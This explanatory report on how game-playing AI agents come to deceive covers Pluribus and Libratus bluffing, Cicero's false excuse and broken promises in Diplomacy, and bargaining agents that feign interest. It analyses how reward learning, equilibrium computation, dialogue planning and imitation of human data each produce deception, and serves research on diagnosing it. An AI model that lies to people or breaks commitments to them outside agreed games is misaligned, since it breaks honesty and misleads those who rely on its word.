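# How Game-Playing AI Comes to Deceive: Outcome Rewards, Equilibrium Search, Dialogue Planning and Imitation of Human Liars

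## Four ways a game agent can come to mislead

Game-playing programs, which researchers call agents, sometimes leave the people they play against believing something false. This happens in poker, in bargaining over a pile of objects, in hidden-role games such as *Among Us*, and in *Diplomacy*, a board game whose players negotiate in private and then all move their armies at once. Some of this is ordinary good play, but some is conduct that the designers had worked to prevent.

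Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, sometimes bets a worthless hand, and an opponent who takes the bet as a sign of strength folds better cards. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero, a *Diplomacy* program from Meta (formerly Facebook), told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) classes this message as a bald-faced lie. Both programs misled somebody, but nothing suggests the same cause. Pluribus bets bad cards because it calculates which hands are worth betting. Calculations about armies would not produce the girlfriend excuse, which looks much more like something people type in chat windows.

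Knowing what causes the behaviour helps in stopping it and in predicting where it will appear next. For example, changing how an agent is scored may not remove a habit it copied from people, and cleaning up its training data won't stop a bluff that follows from the rules of poker.

### What counts as misleading

An agent misleads, or deceives, when its behaviour tends to produce a false belief in another player and benefits the agent. This doesn't imply conscious intent, which is hard to establish for a program. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) borrows a definition that biologists use for animal signals: a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. In a poker bluff, Y is the big bet, X is a strong hand, the response is a fold,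 and the bettor collects the pot.

The benefit clause excludes plain mistakes, and it is fairly easy to check for a game agent because the game has a score. The girlfriend message meets the clause less clearly than the bet does, since Park and colleagues suggest only that the message may have helped by raising the other player's trust.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *AI Deception*, propose three marks for telling deception from error: the signal grows more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. These marks are good evidence of strategy, but it would be a mistake to include the first in the definition of deception when the cause is still in question, because a lie copied from human players need not become more likely as it becomes more useful.

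Other researchers do include intent in their definitions of deception, but they define it by behaviour rather than inner life. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates a definition from Ward and colleagues, in which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives the example of a war game with a defender that is either strong or weak. The attacker does best to attack only if the defender retreats, so a weak defender stands its ground. If the attacker is fixed so that it never attacks, the defender returns to the honest policy of retreating when weak, which shows that it had stood its ground to prevent an attack. Such a definition excludes accidental misleading, which may suit a court but rules out too much in advance for tracing causes.

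Misleading covers several different acts. An agent can bluff without words, by making a move, such as a bet, that represents a stronger position than it holds. In the board game *Stratego*, players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, so the agent DeepNash can chase an enemy piece with a low-ranking scout as if the scout were the top-ranking piece. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this "positive bluffing" and uses "negative bluffing" for passing off a strong piece as a weak one.

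Here, a lie is a statement that contradicts the agent's own inputs, plans or tested knowledge. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has four conditions: someone makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Because this report applies the term to programs, its definition has to use inputs, plans and tested knowledge in place of belief, and it drops the requirement of intent.

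The statement condition is what separates a bluff from a lie. On the traditional account, a man who wears a wig or fakes a limp does not lie, because he makes no statement. A bet is like the limp. The rules let anyone bet any hand, everyone at the table knows this, and a careful opponent can work out roughly what share of such bets have nothing behind them and be wrong only about the hand in front of him. "I will not attack you" is another matter. Its meaning comes from English and not from the rules of the game, and the listener can hold it up against the next move. (Permission is not the difference. *Diplomacy* allows lying as freely as poker allows bluffing.)

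The card game Bluff is a borderline case between bluffing and lying. Players put cards face down and claim that they match an announced rank, so the rules require a claim with every play and encourage false ones. *The Point of No Return* (2026) labels a play deceptive if at least one card doesn't match. Such a play is a lie by the definition above, though it works as a bluff and misleads nobody about the kind of game being played.

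A broken promise is a stated commitment that the agent's later move contradicts, whether or not the agent planned to break it. Researchers find broken promises by comparing what the agent says with its moves. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) (an LLM is a large language model, a program that generates text) sorts the mismatches into backstabs, where the agent signals peace and attacks; diversions, where it names one target and attacks another; and bluffs, where it announces an attack and makes none. This use of "bluff" is looser than the one above. A mismatch doesn't show when the agent decided to break its word. It may never have planned to keep it, or it may have dropped the plan when the board changed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, class false commitments only as strategic deception, defining them as promises the model does not intend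 to honour, and cite Cicero. That is a claim about cause, which needs evidence beyond the mismatch.

In bargaining, an agent can feign interest by asking for an object worth nothing to it, so that giving the object up later looks like a concession. Withholding means staying silent about something that would change the other player's move. The traditional account does not count silence as a lie, but Kenton and colleagues include it in their definition of deception because people expect cooperation from an AI system. True statements can also mislead. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary has a date with her ex-boyfriend. The next day, John asks whether she has seen him this week, and she replies, accurately, that he has been ill for a fortnight, which suggests that she has not.

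### The routes

Every agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In many recent agents the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical settings to improve its outputs as measured by some signal. The four ways an agent can come to mislead differ in what that signal is and in which part of the system chooses the misleading action.

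Reward learning, or reinforcement learning, is trial and error against a score. The agent plays a game, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to a good result more likely next time. If offers that hide the agent's preferences tend to come before good deals, such offers become more common. The trained policy then produces them as a kind of habit, with no fresh calculation during play. Designers often supply the opponents through self-play, in which the agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so training can run without any human games. Kenton and colleagues note that a program can record a win or a loss exactly, whereas outside games the score is usually a rough stand-in for what people want. The score in a game is therefore correct, but it doesn't measure whether the agent's offers were honest.

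Equilibrium computation starts from the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses to paper, so the safe plan is to choose at random, giving each option a probability of one third. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The same approach applies to poker, where some cards are hidden. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind Pluribus, explains in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that if a program bet only good hands, its opponents would learn to fold. The solution therefore bets some bad hands too, sparingly and unpredictably. "Bluffing is a mathematical phenomenon that automatically emerges in the output of these algorithms," Tuomas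 Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon told Communications of the ACM. The algorithm works from the game's own payoffs, and the strategy it computes selects the bluff. Some programs compute the strategy beforehand and store it. Others, including Sandholm's Libratus, also solve the current situation in finer detail during play.

In dialogue planning, the agent drafts several messages during play, simulates how the conversation and the game would continue after each, and sends the one whose simulated outcomes score best on average. The simulation needs a model of the other player, which usually comes from records of people. If the simulated partners hand over more whenever the agent claims to need the hats, the planner will select that claim whether or not it is true, because it compares only the forecast outcomes. Even if the network that drafts the messages has learned only to sound like a person,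 the planner can select a lie because it scores messages by their expected payoff.

A model can learn to mislead by imitation, without any score from the game. It is trained to predict what people did or said in recorded data, as language models are at first. Kenton and colleagues describe removing the last word of a sentence and training the network to predict it from the rest. If the training data contains messages from players who stall, flatter and lie, the model learns to produce such messages too. It generates text by sampling continuations according to their probability, and some of the likely ones will be misleading.

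The routes overlap. Poker programs that compute equilibria also use self-play (Pluribus spent eight days playing copies of itself), so self-play alone does not show which route an agent took. Most agents that talk start from imitation, because training on wins and losses alone would not lead a network to use English. Designers then add reward learning or a planner. They often also pull the agent toward a human reference policy, a model of what people would do, so that human partners can still understand its play. Released language models go through post-training, which is everything after the text-prediction stage, including reward learning. For systems built in layers like this, asking which route produced the deception usually means asking which layer raised its rate, and by how much.

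### Telling the routes apart

Shi and colleagues imagine a chatbot that overstates the clinical evidence for a supplement. It may lack the facts, it may have learned from reward to agree with users, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. The false statement looks the same in each case, and they argue that the difference lies in the best-supported explanation. Finding that explanation for a game agent means changing something and seeing what happens to the deception. The most important things to change are the payoffs, the human data, and the planner, which an experimenter can switch off.

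Changing the payoffs may not change a trained agent's behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A mouse that learns the cheese has moved from the right square to the left will go left. A thermostat will carry on as before if its heater starts cooling the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. A network trained by reward learning usually resembles the thermostat, because its policy is frozen once training stops and only the training process adapts. By this definition, many programs that researchers call agents are not agents. An experimenter who changes the payoffs and replays the old network may see no change and wrongly conclude that payoffs had nothing to do with the lying. The payoff test therefore needs results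 for the agent both as it stands and after retraining.

| Route | Payoffs change, no retraining | Payoffs change, then retraining or re-solving | Human data change | Planner switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learning | No change; the policy is frozen | Deception follows what it now earns | Little change, unless training began from human data | No change |
| Equilibrium computation | No change in a stored strategy; a new rate if the program solves during play | A new rate, which calculation can give in advance | No change | No change in a stored strategy; otherwise back to the stored rate |
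| Dialogue planning | Changes at once, if the planner scores by the new payoffs | Same as without retraining | Changes, because drafts and forecast replies both come from the data | Falls to the rate of the underlying model |
| Imitation | No change, unless the model reads the payoffs | No change if the data stay the same | Falls if the lies come out of the data | No change |

An experimenter could retrain the agent that feigns interest in worthless hats, changing the scoring so that both sides get the same points however they bargain. If the agent learned the trick from reward, the trick should fade because it no longer affects the score. If the agent copied it from people, training on the same records should bring it back.

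The exception "unless the model reads the payoffs" matters because human players may lie more when they gain more from it. A model that sees the payoffs in its input and faithfully copies such people will do the same, even if it was never trained on rewards. Sensitivity to incentives, which Shi and colleagues list among the ways to detect strategic deception, is therefore weaker evidence in a model trained on human text than in one trained from scratch. Results from switching off a planner are also hard to interpret, because the agent may become worse at the game overall and lie less only because it does everything less effectively. A useful experiment has to report both how well the agent plays and how often it deceives.

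For explanations based on payoffs, researchers can calculate how often an equilibrium strategy bluffs before anyone has built an agent, though a real program may bluff for other reasons. Imitation can't explain deception by agents trained without human data, because they had no people to copy. The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove or add one component, such as the planner, and leave the rest unchanged. Studies of the human data show how often the people in the records lied, which is the rate imitation predicts. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether an agent lies more than the people it learned from.

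Fine-tuning experiments train an existing language model further for profit or victory and measure deception before and after, which tests the effect of adding reward to imitation. Audits of game records involve no intervention. They can establish that a message was false or that a promise was broken, and if the logs preserve the agent's plans, they can also show when the decision was made. But a transcript alone seldom shows which component was responsible. Observation of released models provides even weaker evidence about cause. The experimenter can rewrite the instructions and the stated payoffs but usually cannot retrain the model or inspect its data, and the model reads those payoffs as text rather than being trained on them.

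## What game theory predicts before any agent is trained

We can calculate by hand how often a careful poker player should bluff, and how much a reward should raise the rate of a lie that people already tell. Both results give a baseline for judging real agents.

### A game with one bet

In a simplified poker game, there are two chips in the pot. The bettor holds an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the opponent always holds a king, which beats the queen and loses to the ace. Both players know this, but only the bettor knows whether the bettor's card is the ace or the queen. The bettor can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one chip. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding one chip, in which case the higher card wins all four chips.

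The bettor's take is the number of chips they collect from the pot minus any chip they bet. With an ace, the take is 2 if the bettor checks or the opponent folds, and 3 if the opponent calls. With a queen, it is 0 if the bettor checks, 2 if the opponent folds to a bet, and −1 if the opponent calls.

Betting an ace never leaves the bettor worse off, so the bettor always does it, and the only decision left to work out is what to do with a queen. If the bettor never bluffs, every bet means an ace, so the opponent always folds and the bettor wins 2 chips with the ace, the same as without a bet. The bettor's average over the two cards is 1 chip.

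Now let the bettor bet a queen with probability b. For every bet with an ace there are, on average, b bets with a queen. A call wins 3 chips against a queen (the two in the pot and the bettor's one) and loses 1 against an ace, so calling breaks even when

3 × b = 1 × 1, which gives b = 1/3.

The opponent does best to fold every time if the bluffing rate is below one third, and to call every time if it is above. If the opponent knows the rate and responds as well as possible, the bettor can expect the following.

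| How often the bettor bets a queen | Opponent's best response | Bettor's average take |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | 1 |
| 1 time in 6 | Always fold | 7/6 |
| 1 time in 3 | Either | 4/3 |
| 1 time in 2 | Always call | 5/4 |
| Always | Always call | 1 |

The same kind of argument gives the opponent's calling rate. Betting a queen gains 2 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls. If the opponent calls with probability c, the bluff breaks even when 2 × (1 − c) = c, so c = 2/3. If the opponent called less often, the bettor would gain by bluffing with every queen, whereas more frequent calling would lead the bettor to stop bluffing, and the opponent would then lose by calling bets made with aces. The game's Nash equilibrium is therefore for the bettor to bluff with one queen in three and the opponent to call two bets in three, since neither can gain by changing strategy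 alone.

The extra third of a chip comes from the aces. At equilibrium, betting a queen earns 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as checking it. Betting an ace earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 3 = 8/3, up from 2, because the bluffs give the opponent a reason to call. Averaging 8/3 with 0 gives 4/3.

This causes trouble for the formal definition of bluffing proposed in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025). The definition requires that the hand be weaker than an observer would expect from such a bet, and that the bet have a higher expected value than the passive alternative. The equilibrium bluff with the queen fails the second test because the two values are equal. A definition of misleading therefore has to attribute the benefit to the policy. The bettor profits from a policy of sometimes bluffing, even though no single bluff is profitable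 on average.

The bluff also misleads only to a limited extent. Before the bet, the opponent should put the chance of an ace at 1/2. After the bet, the opponent should raise it to 3/4, because three bets in four are made with aces. When the card is a queen, the estimate has moved the wrong way, but it is still the best possible estimate given what the opponent knows.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out that in any game with hidden information, the value of an action depends on how likely the player is to take it. A poker bluff loses its value when the player bluffs too often, whereas a good chess move stays good however often someone plays it.

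The bluffing rate also depends on the size of the bet relative to the pot. With a pot of P and a bet of B, the same two equations give a bluffing rate of B/(P + B) and a calling rate of P/(P + B). If the bet in this game rises from one chip to two, the bettor should bluff with half the queens instead of a third.

Real poker is more complicated, and even a three-card game can have many equilibrium bluffing rates. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed a game played with a king, a queen and a jack. Each of two players puts in one chip and receives one card, and each can bet one chip. The pot and the bet are the same size as before, so the break-even condition is also the same, and a player should bet three kings for every jack. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which after a check bets every king and one jack in three. The first player has infinitely many. They can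 bluff with the jack at any rate from zero to one third, as long as they bet the king three times as often and adjust how often they call with a queen. Each of these strategies loses the first player an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

One of those strategies never opens with a bet. Theory therefore fixes the proportion of the first player's bets that are bluffs, but not how often that player bluffs. Two programs could both solve Kuhn's game perfectly and bluff at different rates as the first player, so a low rate would not show that a program had failed to find an equilibrium.

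### How a program arrives at the bluff

Two equations are enough for a game with one bet. The two-player version of Texas hold'em without betting limits has about 10^161 decision points, as Brown and Sandholm note, and nobody can write equations for all of them. Poker programs instead use a method that Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced under the name counterfactual regret minimization. The regret for an action is the amount by which it would have outperformed the strategy in use, added up over all the hands so far. The method repeats a short loop:

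1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions at every decision point.
2. Simulate a hand, and at each of one player's decisions work out what every available action would have earned against the other player's current strategy.
3. Average those earnings, weighting each action by its current probability.
4. Add to each action's regret the difference between its own earnings and the average.
5. In the next hand, choose actions in proportion to their regrets, counting negative regrets as zero.

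Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, summarise the last step as "making future plays proportional to positive regrets".

In the ace-and-queen game, the program starts by betting half its queens, and the simulated opponent starts by calling half the bets. Betting a queen then earns 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and checking earns 0. The program does each half the time, so its average is 0.25. Betting's regret is therefore 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and checking's is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Only betting has a positive regret, so the program bets every queen in the next round. It learns to bluff in one update because an opponent who calls only half the bets folds too often.

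That is far too much bluffing, and the next update corrects it. In the first round, a bet was equally likely to come from an ace or a queen, so calling earned an average of 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 and folding earned 0. If both sides update together, the simulated opponent now calls every time, so betting a queen loses 1 and checking still earns 0. The program was betting every queen, so its average result with a queen is −1. Betting only matches that average, so it gains no regret, and checking beats it by 1, so it gains 1. Total regret is now 0.25 for betting and 0.75 for checking, so the program next bets one queen in four.

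The rates keep swinging for a long time, but the average strategy over all the rounds settles down. The algorithm returns this average, which in this game approaches one bluff for every three queens. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at each decision point keeps it low for the whole game, so a program that plays itself this way computes a Nash equilibrium.

The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision point by the chance that the cards and the other player's choices lead there, leaving out the player's own choices, as if the player had been trying to get there. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting numbers as "what-if" values and defines a strategy's exploitability as how much worse it does against its toughest opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In the one-bet game, never bluffing has an exploitability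 of 1/3 of a chip, the difference between 4/3 and 1. The paper's guarantee for a program that uses this method includes an error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

The regret-minimization loop needs only the rules and the payoffs. It is given no instruction to bluff, no examples of bluffing and no model of an opponent's feelings. Brown and Sandholm used a faster version of it to build the stored strategy of their poker program Libratus. Like reward learning, regret minimization raises the probability of whatever did well, but it compares every alternative at a decision point using the known rules. In two-player games of pure competition, there is also a proof of where it ends up, which ordinary reward learning from sampled results usually lacks.

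### Why words differ from bets

Communications of the ACM points out that players in computer and online poker signal only through bets. A bet can carry information because it puts a chip at risk, and the player is more likely to lose that chip with a queen than with an ace. Talking carries the same risk whichever card the speaker holds.

Suppose the bettor may announce "I have the ace" before acting. If this made the opponent fold more often, the bettor would say it with every queen as well, and it would stop meaning anything. More generally, whatever the players say, the opponent can ignore it and call two bets in three, which holds the bettor to an average of 4/3 chips. The bettor can also ignore the talk and still average at least 4/3. Talk therefore can't change what either player earns on average at equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to any game where one player's gain is the other's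 loss, so a program that solves such a game gains nothing by lying in words.

When the players' interests partly coincide, a message can convey some information even if sending it doesn't directly affect either player's payoff. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much. In the standard example of their model, an adviser knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to guess it exactly, and the adviser wants the guess to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports can't last. If the listener believed them, the adviser would add 0.1, the listener would learn to subtract it, and the adviser would add more.

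A vaguer message can remain credible. If the adviser can say only "low", for numbers below 0.3, or "high", for the rest, the listener guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser whose number is exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the messages. With a smaller number the adviser prefers "low", and with a larger one "high", so telling the truth is the better choice. As the adviser's bias grows, the "low" range shrinks, and it disappears at a bias of 0.25. From that point on, the listener learns nothing from any message.

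The adviser in this example ends up vague rather than false, because the listener knows about the bias and would discount any precise claim. Outright lies work better when some speakers have honest reasons to say the same thing. Suppose a *Diplomacy* player hears a neighbour promise not to attack. Relying on the promise frees an army for use elsewhere, which gains the player 1 point if the promise holds and loses 3 if it doesn't. The player is better off on average relying on such promises as long as fewer than one in four is false. This is the same calculation the king made, and it lets some lies succeed, but only while most of the people making the promise mean it. Lies also succeed more easily against listeners who take words at face value, as people often do and equilibrium players never do.

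Bargaining and alliances both meet the condition that interests partly coincide. If one player mainly wants the books and the other the hats, both gain from finding that out, and each also gains from seeming to give up more than they do. *Diplomacy* is a less obvious case because its players compete for a fixed total. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) scores each player by the square of the supply centres they hold, divided by the sum of everyone's squares, so the seven scores always add up to one. But two neighbours can both do better at the expense of a third, so the argument that talk has no power, which requires exactly two opposed sides, does not apply with seven players.

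Theory predicts that lying can benefit a player in these games, but it doesn't give a rate comparable to the one queen in three. There is always an equilibrium in which everybody ignores talk. There are usually others in which talk matters, and any set of sounds could serve as the code. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play isn't guaranteed to find the code people use, even with unlimited computing power. When designers add human records to help it find that code, human habits, including lying, become part of the calculation.

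### Mixing human data with reward

There is a standard way to combine a model of human behaviour with a score. Let τ(a) be the human reference policy, the probability that a person in this situation would choose the act a, which may be a move or a message. Let Q(a) be the value of the act, meaning the average result the agent can expect from it. The agent's own policy π should earn a high value without straying far from τ, so the designer maximises

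average value − λ × distance from the human policy.

The number λ sets how much each unit of distance costs. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over acts drawn from π, of log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the agent favours acts that people rarely choose. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

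where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, to the power x, and Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with value, and rescales.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that no policy does better than the one in the formula. Let p be that policy and π any policy. By the definition of p, log(π(a)/p(a)) equals log(π(a)/τ(a)) − Q(a)/λ + log Z. If we average this over acts drawn from π and rearrange, we find that the designer's expression equals λ × (log Z − distance from π to p). That distance is zero when π is p and positive otherwise, so the expression is largest when π is p.

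To apply this to lying, sort the possible messages into lies and honest ones, and suppose for simplicity that all the lies have one value and all the honest messages another. Dividing the formula for lies by the formula for honest messages cancels Z and leaves

odds of a lie = human odds of a lie × exp(gain/λ),

where the gain is how much more a lie is worth than an honest message. If people lie in 4% of such messages, the human odds are 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. A gain of 2λ multiplies them by e², about 7.4, which gives odds of 0.31 and a lying rate of about 24%. A gain of 4λ multiplies them by about 55, and the rate becomes 69%.

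| Human lying rate | Lie costs 2λ | No gain | Gain of 2λ | Gain of 4λ | Gain of 6λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 22% | 67% |
| 4% | 0.6% | 4% | 24% | 69% | 94% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

The first column of results shows that the same mechanism can make the agent lie less than the people it learned from if honest messages earn more. The top row shows that reward can't produce an act that the reference policy rules out entirely.

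Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, turned this idea into a planning method for games, piKL. On each turn the program simulates many rounds in which all the players keep adjusting their choices, much as in regret minimization. Q(a) is the average value that the act would have had against the other players' simulated choices so far. In the notation of Bakhtin and colleagues, each round sets the probability of an act in proportion to

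exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)],

where κ is a temperature that falls as the rounds go on. When κ reaches zero, this is exactly τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). The values aren't fixed in advance, though, because they depend on what the other simulated players do, and those players are being pulled toward the human policy too.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method in *Diplomacy* without messages, so their results show how λ affects moves, not lies. An imitation model predicted human moves well but played weakly. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted them about as accurately and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat planning without any pull toward human play by about 5% in score and about 6% in prediction accuracy, so a weak pull made the program both stronger and more human-like. If values are shares of the total score, a lie would need to gain a fifth of the total score for its probability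 to rise from 4% to 24% with λ at 0.1, but only a five-hundredth with λ at 0.001.

A later version of the method is more pointed in what it implies for deception. Bakhtin and colleagues let the program use one range of λ to model everyone at the table and a low λ to choose its own move. They reason that the other players don't know what type of player the agent is. Suppose that a lie is worth 0.02, and that the program models people with a λ of 0.01 but plays with 0.005. It would expect a person in its seat to lie 24% of the time and would itself lie 69% of the time. Halving λ squares the factor that multiplies the odds. (Their agent sent no messages, so nobody has seen it do this.)

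The same formula appears in the training of language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take a model already trained on text, reward it for its answers and penalize it for drifting from where it started. The starting model replaces the human policy, and the best policy is again the starting model's probabilities times exp(reward/λ). They interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or spread it among several if they tie. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result whether the reward comes from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as one for correct answers.

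For a language model, the top row of the table hardly ever applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that these models usually give every next word at least some probability, though whole messages can be so improbable that they practically never occur. The starting model can in principle produce almost any lie, so a large enough reward could make any of them common. Lowering the reward for lying, however, will never remove lies completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for games that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. With a 4% starting rate, lowering the reward by 5λ per lie would still leave about 3 lies in every 10,000 messages.

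### Choosing the best of ten

Instead of using the formula, many dialogue planners send the draft with the best forecast. The result then depends on whether any of the drafts contains a lie. If 4% of the model's messages are lies, the chance of at least one lie in ten independent drafts is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰). If 0.5% are lies, the chance is about 5%.

If the lie has the best forecast whenever it appears, those are also the rates at which the agent lies. The size of the advantage doesn't matter, because the agent picks the best forecast however small its lead. In the formula, raising the rate from 4% to 34% would take a gain of about 2.5λ. The formula also lets the rate climb toward 100% as the gain grows, whereas choosing from ten candidates can never make a lie more than ten times as common as it is in the model. A larger pool raises that limit. With a hundred candidates, the 4% lie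 appears in the pool 98% of the time and the 0.5% lie 39% of the time.

When lies are forecast to do worse than honest messages, the planner sends one only if all ten candidates are lies, which almost never happens when 4% of candidates are lies. If the forecasts are pure noise, it sends lies at the original 4% rate. With the same language model, a planner's lying rate can therefore range from almost zero to 34%, depending on how the forecasts rank lies against honest messages.

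A limit on candidates also matters in piKL. Jacob and colleagues' *Diplomacy* program chooses from at most 30 actions, the ones its imitation model rates most likely. It never plays an action outside that list, however strong the action is and however small λ is.

### What the formula leaves open

The human data and the reward jointly cause an agent's lying, because their effects multiply. If people lie 4% of the time and a gain of 2λ raises the agent's rate to 24%, the extra 20 points can't be credited to reward alone. The same gain adds only about 3 points when people lie 0.5% of the time, and 45 when they lie 20% of the time. The agent won't lie at all if the reference policy contains no lies, and it will lie exactly as often as people do if lying gains it nothing.

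The same final rate of lying can also have different causes. A rate of 24% can come from a human rate of 4% and a gain of 2λ, or from a human rate of 0.5% and a gain of about 4.1λ. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the human rate for the same situations, or several versions of the agent with different values of λ. If the gain stays fixed, then under the formula the log odds of lying rise linearly with 1/λ, starting from the human level where 1/λ is zero. In a real game the gain probably won't stay fixed, because other players stop believing an agent that lies too much.

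All of this describes the best policy under the penalty, which actual training may not reach. Dymetman examines rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, which resemble a win and a loss. As λ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the starting model with its invalid answers removed and its valid answers in their original proportions. If a lie and an honest message are both sure to win, the ratio of lies to honest messages should therefore stay at 1 to 24.

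A network that can't represent that policy exactly may learn a quite different one. In one of Dymetman's examples, the starting model has five possible answers, three of them valid, and the filtered model would give the third answer a probability of 36%. He compares two imperfect policies. One stays close to the filtered model but gives valid answers only 93% of the time. The other gives the third answer 88% of the time and is valid 98% of the time. With a weak enough penalty, the second policy scores higher, although the reward never favoured the third answer over the other two valid ones. If that answer were a lie, its rate would have more than doubled even though valid honest answers receive the same reward. The policy could as easily have favoured one of the honest answers, in which case lying would have nearly disappeared, again without any difference in reward between the valid answers.

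The penalty itself may not work as written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that programmers have to estimate the distance between two language models from samples, because there are too many possible texts to compute it exactly. They compared two common estimates, each placed either in the reward or directly in the quantity that training minimises. Only one of the four combinations pushes the model, on average, in the intended direction. Another has no effect on average whatever the value of λ, and it made training unstable in some of their runs with two language models on mathematics problems. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, uses a third, which trained stably in their tests but doesn't optimise the intended objective. Dymetman adds that some recent work drops the penalty.

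The model also learns only from the messages it produces during training. In the formula, a lie that the starting model would tell once in a billion messages has a positive probability, so a big enough gain would make it common. In practice, the model may never tell that lie during training, in which case the lie is never rewarded.

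## Agents that bluff without having seen a human play

In theory, a program that knows only the rules and payoffs of poker should discover that bluffing is profitable. Researchers have built such programs for full-scale poker and other games with hidden information, and trained them without records of human play, so their bluffs can't be imitations of human ones. A bluff may come from a strategy computed before the match or from search, the calculation a program does about the current situation during play.

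### Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Libratus plays the two-player, no-limit form, in which a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Before its match against professionals, it used regret minimization to solve a simplified version of the game. This version allows fewer bet sizes and, in the last two rounds, treats similar hands as identical, which reduces 2.4 billion possible hands in the final round to 1.25 million groups. Brown and Sandholm call the resulting strategy the blueprint.

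Libratus mostly follows its stored blueprint strategy in the first two rounds. From the third round on, it solves the rest of the hand again in finer detail and treats every possible combination of cards separately. An early bluff therefore usually comes from the blueprint, and a late one from search.

Search can produce unsound bluffing if it assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed. In the ace-and-queen game, suppose the program assumes that the opponent calls two out of every three bets. Betting a queen and checking it then have the same value, so the program could bluff with every queen and expect to lose nothing by it. An opponent who noticed would start calling every time. Earlier poker programs made this kind of assumption when they searched, because they expected the opponent to keep playing according to the blueprint.

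Libratus has a safeguard against this. When it re-solves the rest of a hand, the simulated opponent can collect what the blueprint estimates their cards are worth instead of playing on. The search therefore looks for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off than before, whatever cards they hold. Brown and Sandholm tested the safeguard in three poker games small enough for them to calculate exploitability exactly. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand) per hand, and lower is better.

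| Test game | No search | Search that assumes a fixed opponent | Search with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, small | 91.3 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Two rounds, large | 41.3 | 397 | 9.8 |
| Three rounds | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

In the large two-round game, the unguarded search made the program almost ten times as exploitable as it was without search. These figures don't measure bluffing directly, but bluffing too much or too little can make a poker strategy exploitable.

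Search made Libratus much stronger at the full game. Against Baby Tartanian8, the leading poker program of 2016, the blueprint alone lost by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, so the two were about even. With search, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 thousandths.

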